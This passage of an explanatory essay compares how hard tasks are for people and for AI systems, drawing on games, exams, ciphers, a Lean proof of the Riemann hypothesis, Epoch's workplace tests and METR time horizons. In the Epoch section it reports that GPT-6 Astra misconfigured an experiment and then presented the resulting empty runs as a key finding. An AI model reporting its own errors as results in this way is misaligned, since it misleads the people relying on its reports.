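Language models usually haven't trained for long on one version of a game, so they have less opportunity to overfit in this way. Several groups have tested them in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Its built-in computer opponents have numbered levels, and level 7 is the hardest that doesn't get unfair advantages.

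*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, that won more often at level 7 than at level 6. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, tested a different agent at levels 5 and 6 and found that, as expected, it won less often at level 6.

| Agent's model | Games per level | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
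|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one match-up | 20 | – | 70% | 85% |
| Same, with extra training on the game | 20 | – | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three other match-ups | 60 | – | 55% | 55% |
| Same, with extra training on the game | 60 | – | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40 | 58% | 15% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 68% | 30% | – |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 65% | 28% | – |

A match-up is the pair of factions that the two sides play. The reversal in the first row is probably luck, since it amounts to 17 wins instead of 14, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 45% of the time. In the three other match-ups, which pitted each faction against itself, the win rates at levels 6 and 7 were almost the same. The near-tie over 60 games suggests that the step from level 6 to level 7 made little difference to this agent.

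Wu and Hu's results don't contradict this, because they concern the step from level 5 to level 6. GPT-4o won 15 fewer games out of 40 at level 6, a drop far larger than chance would explain. Their agent also chose only high-level actions, while the Qwen agent had to control individual units, so the two sets of results can't be compared on a single scale.

Stronger models have since won at higher levels than these. In *JEV-Star* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 won both of its games at level 7, though two games are too few to estimate a win rate. It lost at level 8, where the opponent can see more of the map than the player can.

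### Other games and puzzles

In broader tests, agents mostly do worse on harder settings. *Agentick* (2026) covers 37 game-like tasks, each with four difficulty settings that change features such as grid size and the number of obstacles. All four agents it reports on did worse at each harder setting. GPT-5 mini's average success rate fell from 49% on easy to 33% on medium, 22% on hard and 19% on expert, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning fell from 61% to 10%. These are averages over all the tasks, so individual tasks could contain reversals.

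*GameDevBench* (2026) tests whether models can build games, with tasks divided into easy and hard groups. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that did better on the hard tasks. The paper suggests that the model's strong understanding of images helped, but that would explain the result only if the hard tasks depend more on images than the easy ones do.

Models and people can also agree closely on what is hard when nobody has set a difficulty level. *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (Xiao and Yang, 2024) compared models with human records in two games. In one of them, Slay the Spire, players build a deck of cards to fight monsters. The bosses that left GPT-4 with the least health were generally those that beat people most often. Across individual fights, GPT-4's results correlated with people's win rates at 0.87 in the first part of the game and 0.71 in the second.

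Those figures are less impressive than they look, because each part of the game has only three bosses and random guessing would put them in the right order one time in six. GPT-4 also needed a stronger deck than people typically have, since the models won less than 5% of their fights with an average one.

The other game, Wordle, provides better evidence. Players guess a five-letter word, and after each guess they learn which letters are right. Xiao and Yang ran each model 20 times on each of 529 puzzles. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step with strategy tips, its average number of guesses had a correlation of 0.62 with people's. Without reasoning or tips, the correlation was 0.26.

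GPT-4 still played worse than people, averaging 5.12 guesses to their 3.97. A conventional program that chooses guesses by calculating which letters are most likely had the best average in the comparison, 3.55. But its correlation with people on which puzzles were hard was the lowest, at 0.08.

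## Advanced mathematics and exam subjects against elementary ones

Almost everyone agrees on which school subjects are harder than others. Students learn arithmetic years before college mathematics, and later courses build on earlier ones, so people's results should come close to Guttman's cumulative scale. One of the first large exam collections for language models contained an exception to this order.

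### GPT-3 on college and elementary mathematics

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Some subjects have a level in their name, such as "elementary", "college" or "professional". The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. It scored 35.0% on College Mathematics and 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics.

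Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures. It could list the order of operations correctly, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. The scoring method may have made this weakness worse. The researchers took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most likely as its answer, so GPT-3 couldn't write out any working. That probably lowers accuracy more on calculations than on questions about definitions.

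Results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, fit this explanation. The model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, but only 21.3% of problems that combine operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5). Multiplication may account for part of the gap, since GPT-3 got only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. It also did better on three-digit subtraction (94.2%) than on three-digit addition, although children usually find subtraction harder.

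The gap between the two MMLU mathematics tests is weak evidence by itself, though. Each subject has at least 100 questions. If the college test has 100 and the elementary test several hundred, a gap of five points in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time. Both scores are also close to guessing. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score, on average,

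k + (1 − k) / 4

so GPT-3 did about as well as a model that knew 13% of the college answers and 7% of the elementary ones.

GPT-3's scores varied more by subject than by level. It scored 47.4% on College Medicine and 26% on College Chemistry, its worst subject. This 21-point gap between two college-level tests is about four times the gap between the two mathematics tests.

Some small models still do better on advanced material. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) tested models that run on local computers. Qwen3:4b got 97.4% on advanced probability and statistics but 78.3% on 644 problems for Grade 8 (about age 13). Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the question sets may differ in more than level. Qwen3:4b and another model, Gemma3:4b, both did worst on the same Grade 8 category, expressions and equations, where they scored 59.1% and 50.5%. The algebra may be hard for both models,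 or those questions may be written or graded oddly.

The strongest models now do very well on advanced mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Such a model can very likely do nearly everything in a school textbook too, but the score supports that conclusion only if problems that are easier for people are also easier for the model.

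### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems over two days. The organizers usually put the easiest problem first each day and the hardest last. In 2024 Google DeepMind unofficially entered two systems, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four problems, enough for a silver medal.

| Problem | Subject | Usual difficulty at this position | Result |
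|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Easy | Solved |
| 2 | Number theory | Medium | Solved |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Hard | Missed |
| 4 | Geometry | Easy | Solved |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Medium | Missed |
| 6 | Algebra | Hard | Solved |

AlphaProof solved three non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including Problem 6, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as the hardest of the competition. Only five contestants solved Problem 6 completely. AlphaProof did not solve Problems 3 and 5. Problem 3 was hard for people too, so the reversal is between Problems 5 and 6.

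Six problems is a very small sample, but if the two misses had been random, both would have been in combinatorics one time in 15. A specific weakness in combinatorics is therefore plausible, and the way AlphaProof worked could explain it.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This made training easier, because the system could learn by trial and error from about 80 million problems without a person marking its answers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, it also trained on many variants of the contest problem it was trying to solve, with Lean checking each attempt.

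But someone first has to state the problem in Lean. Problem 6 is about functions on the rational numbers that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs, which translates almost directly. Problem 5 is to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a large board with hidden monsters. A formal version has to define the board, the snail's paths, what it learns from each failure, and what counts as a strategy, all of which people understand from a short story. If the translation is long and awkward, every proof about it will be too, so the formal problem may be much harder than the one the contestants solved.

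Later systems narrowed the gap. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that one Lean-based system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam contest for undergraduates, and that two others solved all 12. At the 2025 olympiad, the system in *Aristotle* (2025) reached gold-medal level with Lean proofs of Problems 1 to 5. It did not produce a proof of Problem 6, a combinatorics problem in a position used for hard problems. This failure is equally consistent with the problem being hard by human standards and with the system being weak at combinatorics.

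### The same cipher with a different number

The olympiad problems differ in many ways at once. A cleaner test changes only how common a task is. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whether the shift is 12 or 13. McCoy, Yao and colleagues report in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, partly because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

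GPT-4 received the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the version shifted by 13 letters as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but it decoded the version shifted by 12 letters as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words of the wrong answer each have the right number of letters, so GPT-4 seems to have used some of the coded text and filled in the rest with a likely sentence.

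The two ciphers aren't perfectly matched. The alphabet has 26 letters, so a shift of 13 gives the same result in either direction, while a solver who shifts the wrong way by 12 gets nonsense. But GPT-4's wrong answer doesn't look like that mistake, and McCoy and colleagues found similar effects in tasks without this quirk. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

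They also varied how likely the text itself was, for instance by using a normal sentence or a random-looking string of words. These are some of GPT-4's accuracy figures:

| Task | What changes | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | The rules | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
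| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The text to encode | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues trace these effects to how language models learn, which is mostly by predicting the next word of internet text. Common answers have an advantage even when a task's rules fully determine the one correct answer. In one example, the longer of two strings was easier to count because the number 30 is more common in text than 29. GPT-4 counted a string of 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a string of 29.

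GPT-4 didn't have the long written reasoning of later models. A reasoning model can write out the alphabet and move one letter at a time, or run a short program in which the shift is just a number. It shouldn't need to have seen a particular shift before, so the two ciphers should now be about equally easy. Llama 3.3's trouble with Verma's reworded pigeon formulas suggests that familiarity still mattered in 2026 for models that answer without such reasoning.

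### A famous proof and ordinary office work

Familiarity with the answer can't explain the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no earlier proof to remember. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found by working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates is probably more than people had ever written in the language.

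Three days earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published results on much more ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82% against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analyzing a data center, though. Fable 5.2 had just set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

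In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compared AI agents' work on freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with what a paid professional had delivered. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release.

By any human measure, proving the Riemann hypothesis was harder than the work Epoch's staff do every week, since nobody had managed it in more than 160 years of trying. But the two kinds of work also differ in several ways that have little to do with difficulty.

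### Checking and repeated attempts

Lean rejects a proof if a single step doesn't follow, and the check is quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checking program accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

Checking each step can greatly improve the odds of success on long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checks, it would get the whole proof right about once in 23,000 tries. If a checker catches each wrong step immediately and the system tries again, it will finish after about 1,010 tries at individual steps. This example overstates the benefit, however, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads toward a proof, so the system still has to find an approach that works.

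A checker also makes it worthwhile to try many approaches. Suppose a system produces an acceptable result once in 1,000 attempts. After 5,000 attempts it has a 99% chance of at least one success, and a reliable checker will find it. Without a checker, the system has to pick an attempt at random, and its chance of success stays at 0.1%.

In Anthropic's earlier work on the hypothesis, employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and told it to "believe in yourself" after a first run failed, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote 31 million tokens in total. It didn't prove the hypothesis that time, but it improved a related bound. Anthropic describes the improvement as an unintended by-product. Two of its mathematicians then examined the result while Claude and another employee produced a version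 in Lean.

Most of Epoch's tasks have no automatic check like the one Lean runs on proofs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Nothing in the task stopped it, whereas a comparable mistake in a Lean proof would have produced an error message.

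More attempts might not have helped much either, because a system gains little from them if it can't recognize the best one. Hong found that the models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Clear goals and human help

The goal of the proof was also unusually precise. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that specialists had examined it carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof proves exactly that statement. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Once that is settled, there is no remaining dispute about whether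 the proof is correct.

In Epoch's work, figuring out what counts as good is often part of the task. When Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new graphic, it crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on ones that involve judgment or learning a pattern from examples. This comparison is better evidence that clear goals matter than the contrast with the Riemann hypothesis, because it involves the same models in the same workplace. But the tasks still differ in other ways, such as coding being easier to check.

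Claude had expert help with the proof, while Epoch wanted to know whether models could complete its tasks on their own, so the standards for success differ. A proof counts no matter how much a mathematician contributed, whereas a draft that an Epoch researcher could fix in ten minutes is a failure, even if it saved the researcher a day. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such drafts can be useful.

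The choice of tasks also exaggerates the contrast. The Riemann hypothesis became an example because AI succeeded at it, and the public rarely hears about the problems on which AI failed. Epoch's selection has the opposite bias, because a test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing that models fail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

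### Different skills or a faulty scale?

One might object that none of this reveals a fault in a difficulty scale, because nobody had placed the Riemann hypothesis and Epoch's graphics on the same one. They call for different skills, like the ledger and the plant disease in the first section. People have uneven skills too, and many excellent mathematicians would design a bad chart.

The objection is largely right about the Riemann proof and Epoch's tasks, which differ from each other in too many ways for the comparison to show what makes work hard for AI. It is weaker against the olympiad result because the organizers did put those six problems in order, although the problems come from different branches of mathematics. It has almost no force against the ciphers, which require the same skill and differ only in the number.

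A person who can do research mathematics can usually learn routine office work, so it is reasonable to infer the second ability from the first. That inference is much less safe for AI systems. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove theorems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

A better test would keep the subject fixed and vary only how easy the work is to check. The Riemann proof allows a rough version of that test, because a proof should also help people understand why the theorem is true, and no program can check that. Four days after the release, Williams reported that the proof was too long and too rough for mathematicians to judge whether it contained the new ideas they hoped for. This may only reflect haste, since Alpöge had released the code before writing a conventional paper.

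Forecasters may also have been misled about mathematics by how hard its problems are for people. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. One proof doesn't show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable.

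## How well human difficulty predicts AI success overall

The reversals described so far are a biased sample, because most became known for breaking the usual order. A fair estimate of how often human difficulty wrongly predicts AI success requires a large set of tasks not chosen for their surprising results. METR's work on time horizons comes closest. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people take.

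### METR's curve

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password. An eight-hour task is to write GPU code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

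Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of unusually slow ones. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the time themselves. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the group fitted a curve to its results:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

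Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and a slope for each model instead of each task.

The horizons ran from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and doubled about every seven months. Human difficulty was a good guide to AI success on these tasks. The time humans took accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate, equivalent to a correlation with a strength of about 0.9.

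### A good fit over a very wide range

Part of that fit comes from mixing different kinds of task. The 66 shortest tasks are single-step questions, many of them multiple choice, while most of the others involve working with files and code. OpenAI's o1 solved 100% of the single-step tasks, 54% of the main set and 7% of the eight-hour research projects. Any scale that puts these three groups in the right order will fit well, even if it predicts little within each group. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the single-step tasks end.

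*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed a newer version of METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The original method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and AI difficulty from the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the original method did on all 12 measures they tried.

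The time people take on short tasks may only partly reflect how hard the tasks are. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks in that range might take different amounts of time mainly because one has more to read.

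Correlations also shrink when a test covers a narrower range of difficulty. Suppose human time has a correlation of 0.9 with AI difficulty across all of METR's tasks. In a set with one-fifth of the spread in human time (on a logarithmic scale) and the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would be only about 0.4. Most tests with easy, medium and hard levels cover a much narrower range than METR's tasks, which take humans from one second to 30 hours. For example, the Medium and High competitions in MLE-bench differ only in whether an engineer would need more or less than 10 hours.

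The relationship is also weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlates only weakly with AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that people do simple spatial reasoning quickly but AI systems find it hard, while AI can quickly do some jobs that would take people an extremely long time.

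### Reversals on a sound scale

Even if METR's curve were exactly right, single reversals would be common. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 (both values are invented). Its chance of passing is 1 / (1 + 0.25^0.6), or 70%, for a 15-minute task and 1 / (1 + 4^0.6), or 30%, for a 4-hour task. If the two results are independent, the model will fail the shorter task and pass the longer one about 9% of the time.

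| | Passes the 4-hour task | Fails the 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the 15-minute task | 21% | 49% |
| Fails the 15-minute task | 9% | 21% |

The model fails the short task and passes the long one in 9% of pairs, even though the long task takes people 16 times as long. Someone who looks at ten of these pairs has a 62% chance of finding at least one such reversal. Among pairs with one pass and one failure, about one in six is a reversal. For a one-hour task and a two-hour task, the chance of a reversal is 20%.

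The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had somewhat steeper curves. Their horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long as those for 50% success, which implies a β of about 0.86. With that slope, the 9% falls to about 5%.

Averages over many tasks are much more stable. With 50 independent tasks of each length, the model in the example would almost never do better on the 4-hour ones. This scatter therefore can't explain why DeepSeek R1 scored 24 points higher on Level 2 of KernelBench than on Level 1, since each level has 100 tasks. It could easily explain a single unexpected pass on a professional hacking challenge.

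Some reversals are expected even on a sound scale, and they will often recur on a second attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at the same task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if only human time, the system's ability and luck mattered. A surprising failure usually reflects something about the task, so checking the scale takes more tasks of the same length instead of more attempts, as with the long Kaggle projects.

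### What human time misses

Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success rate on each task with the rate predicted from how long the task takes people. These differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Something other than length seems to make certain tasks hard for AI systems in general. Errors in the human times could also contribute. If the only people who finished a task were unusually slow, every model would seem to do unexpectedly well on it.

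The group's main candidate was "messiness". They checked each of the longer tasks for 16 features, such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the surroundings change during the work, and whether an answer is hard to check. With each additional feature, success fell about 8 percentage points further below what task length predicted. The messiness score explained about 25% of the variation that human time left unexplained. However, the researchers picked features they expected to cause trouble for AI, which probably exaggerates the effect.

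The label also depends on whose time it records. METR gave models and outside contractors some real jobs from one of its own code repositories, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. This table shows two of the jobs:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error caused by a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.875 |
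| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |

The two jobs look about equally hard by either measure of human time, but o1 usually did the first well, while none of the three models tested succeeded at the second in 30 attempts between them. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors' times were more consistent with the models' results overall, perhaps because neither contractors nor models knew the code beforehand. However, contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code.

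In one experiment, o1 did better on the version of a task that took people longer. People and models had to find a fact in a collection of documents. In the messier version, the researchers gave files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People's time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report", and o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. If each version had about half of the roughly 100 runs, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance at least 10% of the time, but o1's search behavior makes it plausible that removing the misleading name helped.

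### Longer tasks and less certain times

Many of METR's tasks are now too easy for the best AI systems. Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the set has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses. The best models also solve nearly all the tasks, so their results differ little.

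METR published results on a harder set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task, so timing people on a single 30-hour task would take about 120 hours of skilled work.

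Uncertainty about human completion times affects the level of METR's time horizons more than their growth. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for small samples, failed attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could also change.

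METR's new set also includes tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than 12 hours, the time horizon that Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone judging difficulty by time alone would have expected the models to succeed.

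### Comparing people and models question by question

Other researchers have compared how hard individual exam questions are for humans and for AI, usually over a much narrower range of difficulty than METR's. In their results, human difficulty labels seem to predict AI success far less well.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranks questions from six benchmarks by their estimated difficulty for AI, using the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each benchmark. It then compares this ranking with rankings based on features that people often use as signs of difficulty. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

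| Benchmark | Sign of difficulty | Rank correlation with AI difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Length of the answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

The first two rows show the highest correlations found. On ARC, a set of school science questions, even school grade and experts' ratings had only weak positive correlations with how hard the questions were for AI.

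Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. That conclusion is reasonable for ARC, but most of their measures describe the questions rather than how well people did on them. A question with a long answer isn't necessarily hard for a person either. The weak correlations are therefore better evidence against these proxies than against human difficulty itself.

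To rank questions by AI performance in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding and colleagues searched for a group of models whose ranking best matched people's judgments. The 94% agreement on arithmetic problems therefore shows that some group of models ranks these problems much as people do, but it is weaker evidence that the problems people find hard are also hard for models in general. Even after this search, agreement was much lower on science and commonsense questions.

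Comparisons that used people's expectations of difficulty directly have found more agreement, with exceptions on easy questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But larger models with more training to follow instructions still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. They also declined to answer less often than earlier models and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible.

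A curve like METR's predicts some failures on easy tasks. The model in the invented example, which has a one-hour horizon, would fail about 8% of one-minute tasks. A model with a ten-hour horizon and the same slope would still fail 2%. Errors on easy items therefore don't show that a difficulty scale is wrong unless they are more common than the curve predicts.

### Training on one level of difficulty

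If difficulty is a single scale, we might expect training on hard questions to help with easy ones. Kordi and colleagues tested this by dividing each benchmark into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest for AI, and training models on one group at a time. They used seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and helped less as the gap widened. On BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, training on the hardest groups made models worse at easy questions than they were without it. Earlier work by Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data was almost as good as training on hard data, even for hard questions. Kordi and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because earlier studies used human measures of difficulty and only two or three levels.

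The experiment shows that training on a narrow set of questions has narrow benefits, at least for fairly small models. It doesn't show that models which solve hard questions usually fail easy ones. Before this training, Kordi and colleagues checked their difficulty ranking on Qwen3 models whose answers hadn't contributed to it, and accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. A difficulty scale based on some AI systems can therefore predict results for others, even if training on one part of the scale doesn't transfer well to the rest.

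### Signs of difficulty inside the models

Models may also carry information about human difficulty that doesn't show in their answers. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used probes to look for it in 60 models. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activity, here to predict how hard a question is before the model starts answering.

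For contest mathematics problems labeled by students' results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the labels. For arithmetic word problems labeled by the results of many language models, the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than AI difficulty. But the two kinds of label were for different sets of questions, which could explain the gap. The labels based on language models also measured difficulty for other models, which may differ from difficulty for the model being probed.

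A follow-up avoided both problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used the same contest problems for both labels and measured each model's own success rate. The gap remained:

| Model | Probe for human difficulty | Probe for the model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.64 |
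| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The problems' wording explains much of the success with human difficulty. A simple formula that used only the words in each problem, with no access to the model, reached 0.72 to 0.74. Contest problems that are hard for students apparently tend to be worded differently from easier ones.

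Even when a probe can find human difficulty in a model, human difficulty may not be the best predictor of what the model can do. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty labels did, at every reasoning setting. As the model reasoned for longer, the rank correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty predicted by the probe trained on its results fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model still wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it solved them reliably.

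This fall could mean that reasoning makes what is hard for AI less like what is hard for humans, but it may partly come from how success was measured. The researchers sampled only five answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, so its success rate on each problem could take only six values. If longer reasoning led the model to answer most problems correctly all five times, a probe or a human label would have little variation left to predict.

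### Rating separate demands

A more detailed label could describe what a task requires instead of ranking it as easy or hard. METR's messiness score does this roughly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does it in much more detail, using 18 scales for different demands, such as kinds of reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. A language model rates each question on every scale, and a system's results on the rated questions then give a profile of its abilities.

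People did better on the ledger tasks from the first section, and AI systems did better on the plant disease tasks. A single difficulty number per task can't predict both results, but separate ratings for tracking and knowledge can.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the approach on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They trained a program to predict from the 18 ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. It did better than programs that used the questions' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training. Success on new tasks matters because 18 ratings can fit past results more closely than one number can, even if they don't capture real demands.

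Ratings like these could explain some of the earlier reversals. A good rater would score the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs high for length and low for planning, and do the reverse for the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat. But the rater would have to notice that the longer puzzle repeats a single pattern. Ratings of a task's content also don't account for how high the bar for success is. They wouldn't show that a reference program was slow or that few good teams had entered a Kaggle contest, and they would reflect a shortcut in a hacking challenge only if the rater found it.

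## Test suites ordered by difficulty

An ordered suite arranges tests from easy to hard, and people read a system's results as its position in that order. A tester who trusts the order can skip some tasks and infer how the system would have done on them. When a nominally harder task turns out to be easier, some of those inferences are wrong, and how much this matters depends on how the tester uses the order.

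### Stopping after a failed level

Many psychological tests end early if the person makes too many errors. *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests* (Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken, 2025) traces this practice to Guttman's cumulative scale, where there is nothing more to learn after the first failure. Because people sometimes slip up or guess correctly, most tests allow a few errors before stopping. In one part of the WISC-V, an intelligence test for children, the examiner stops after two errors in a row.

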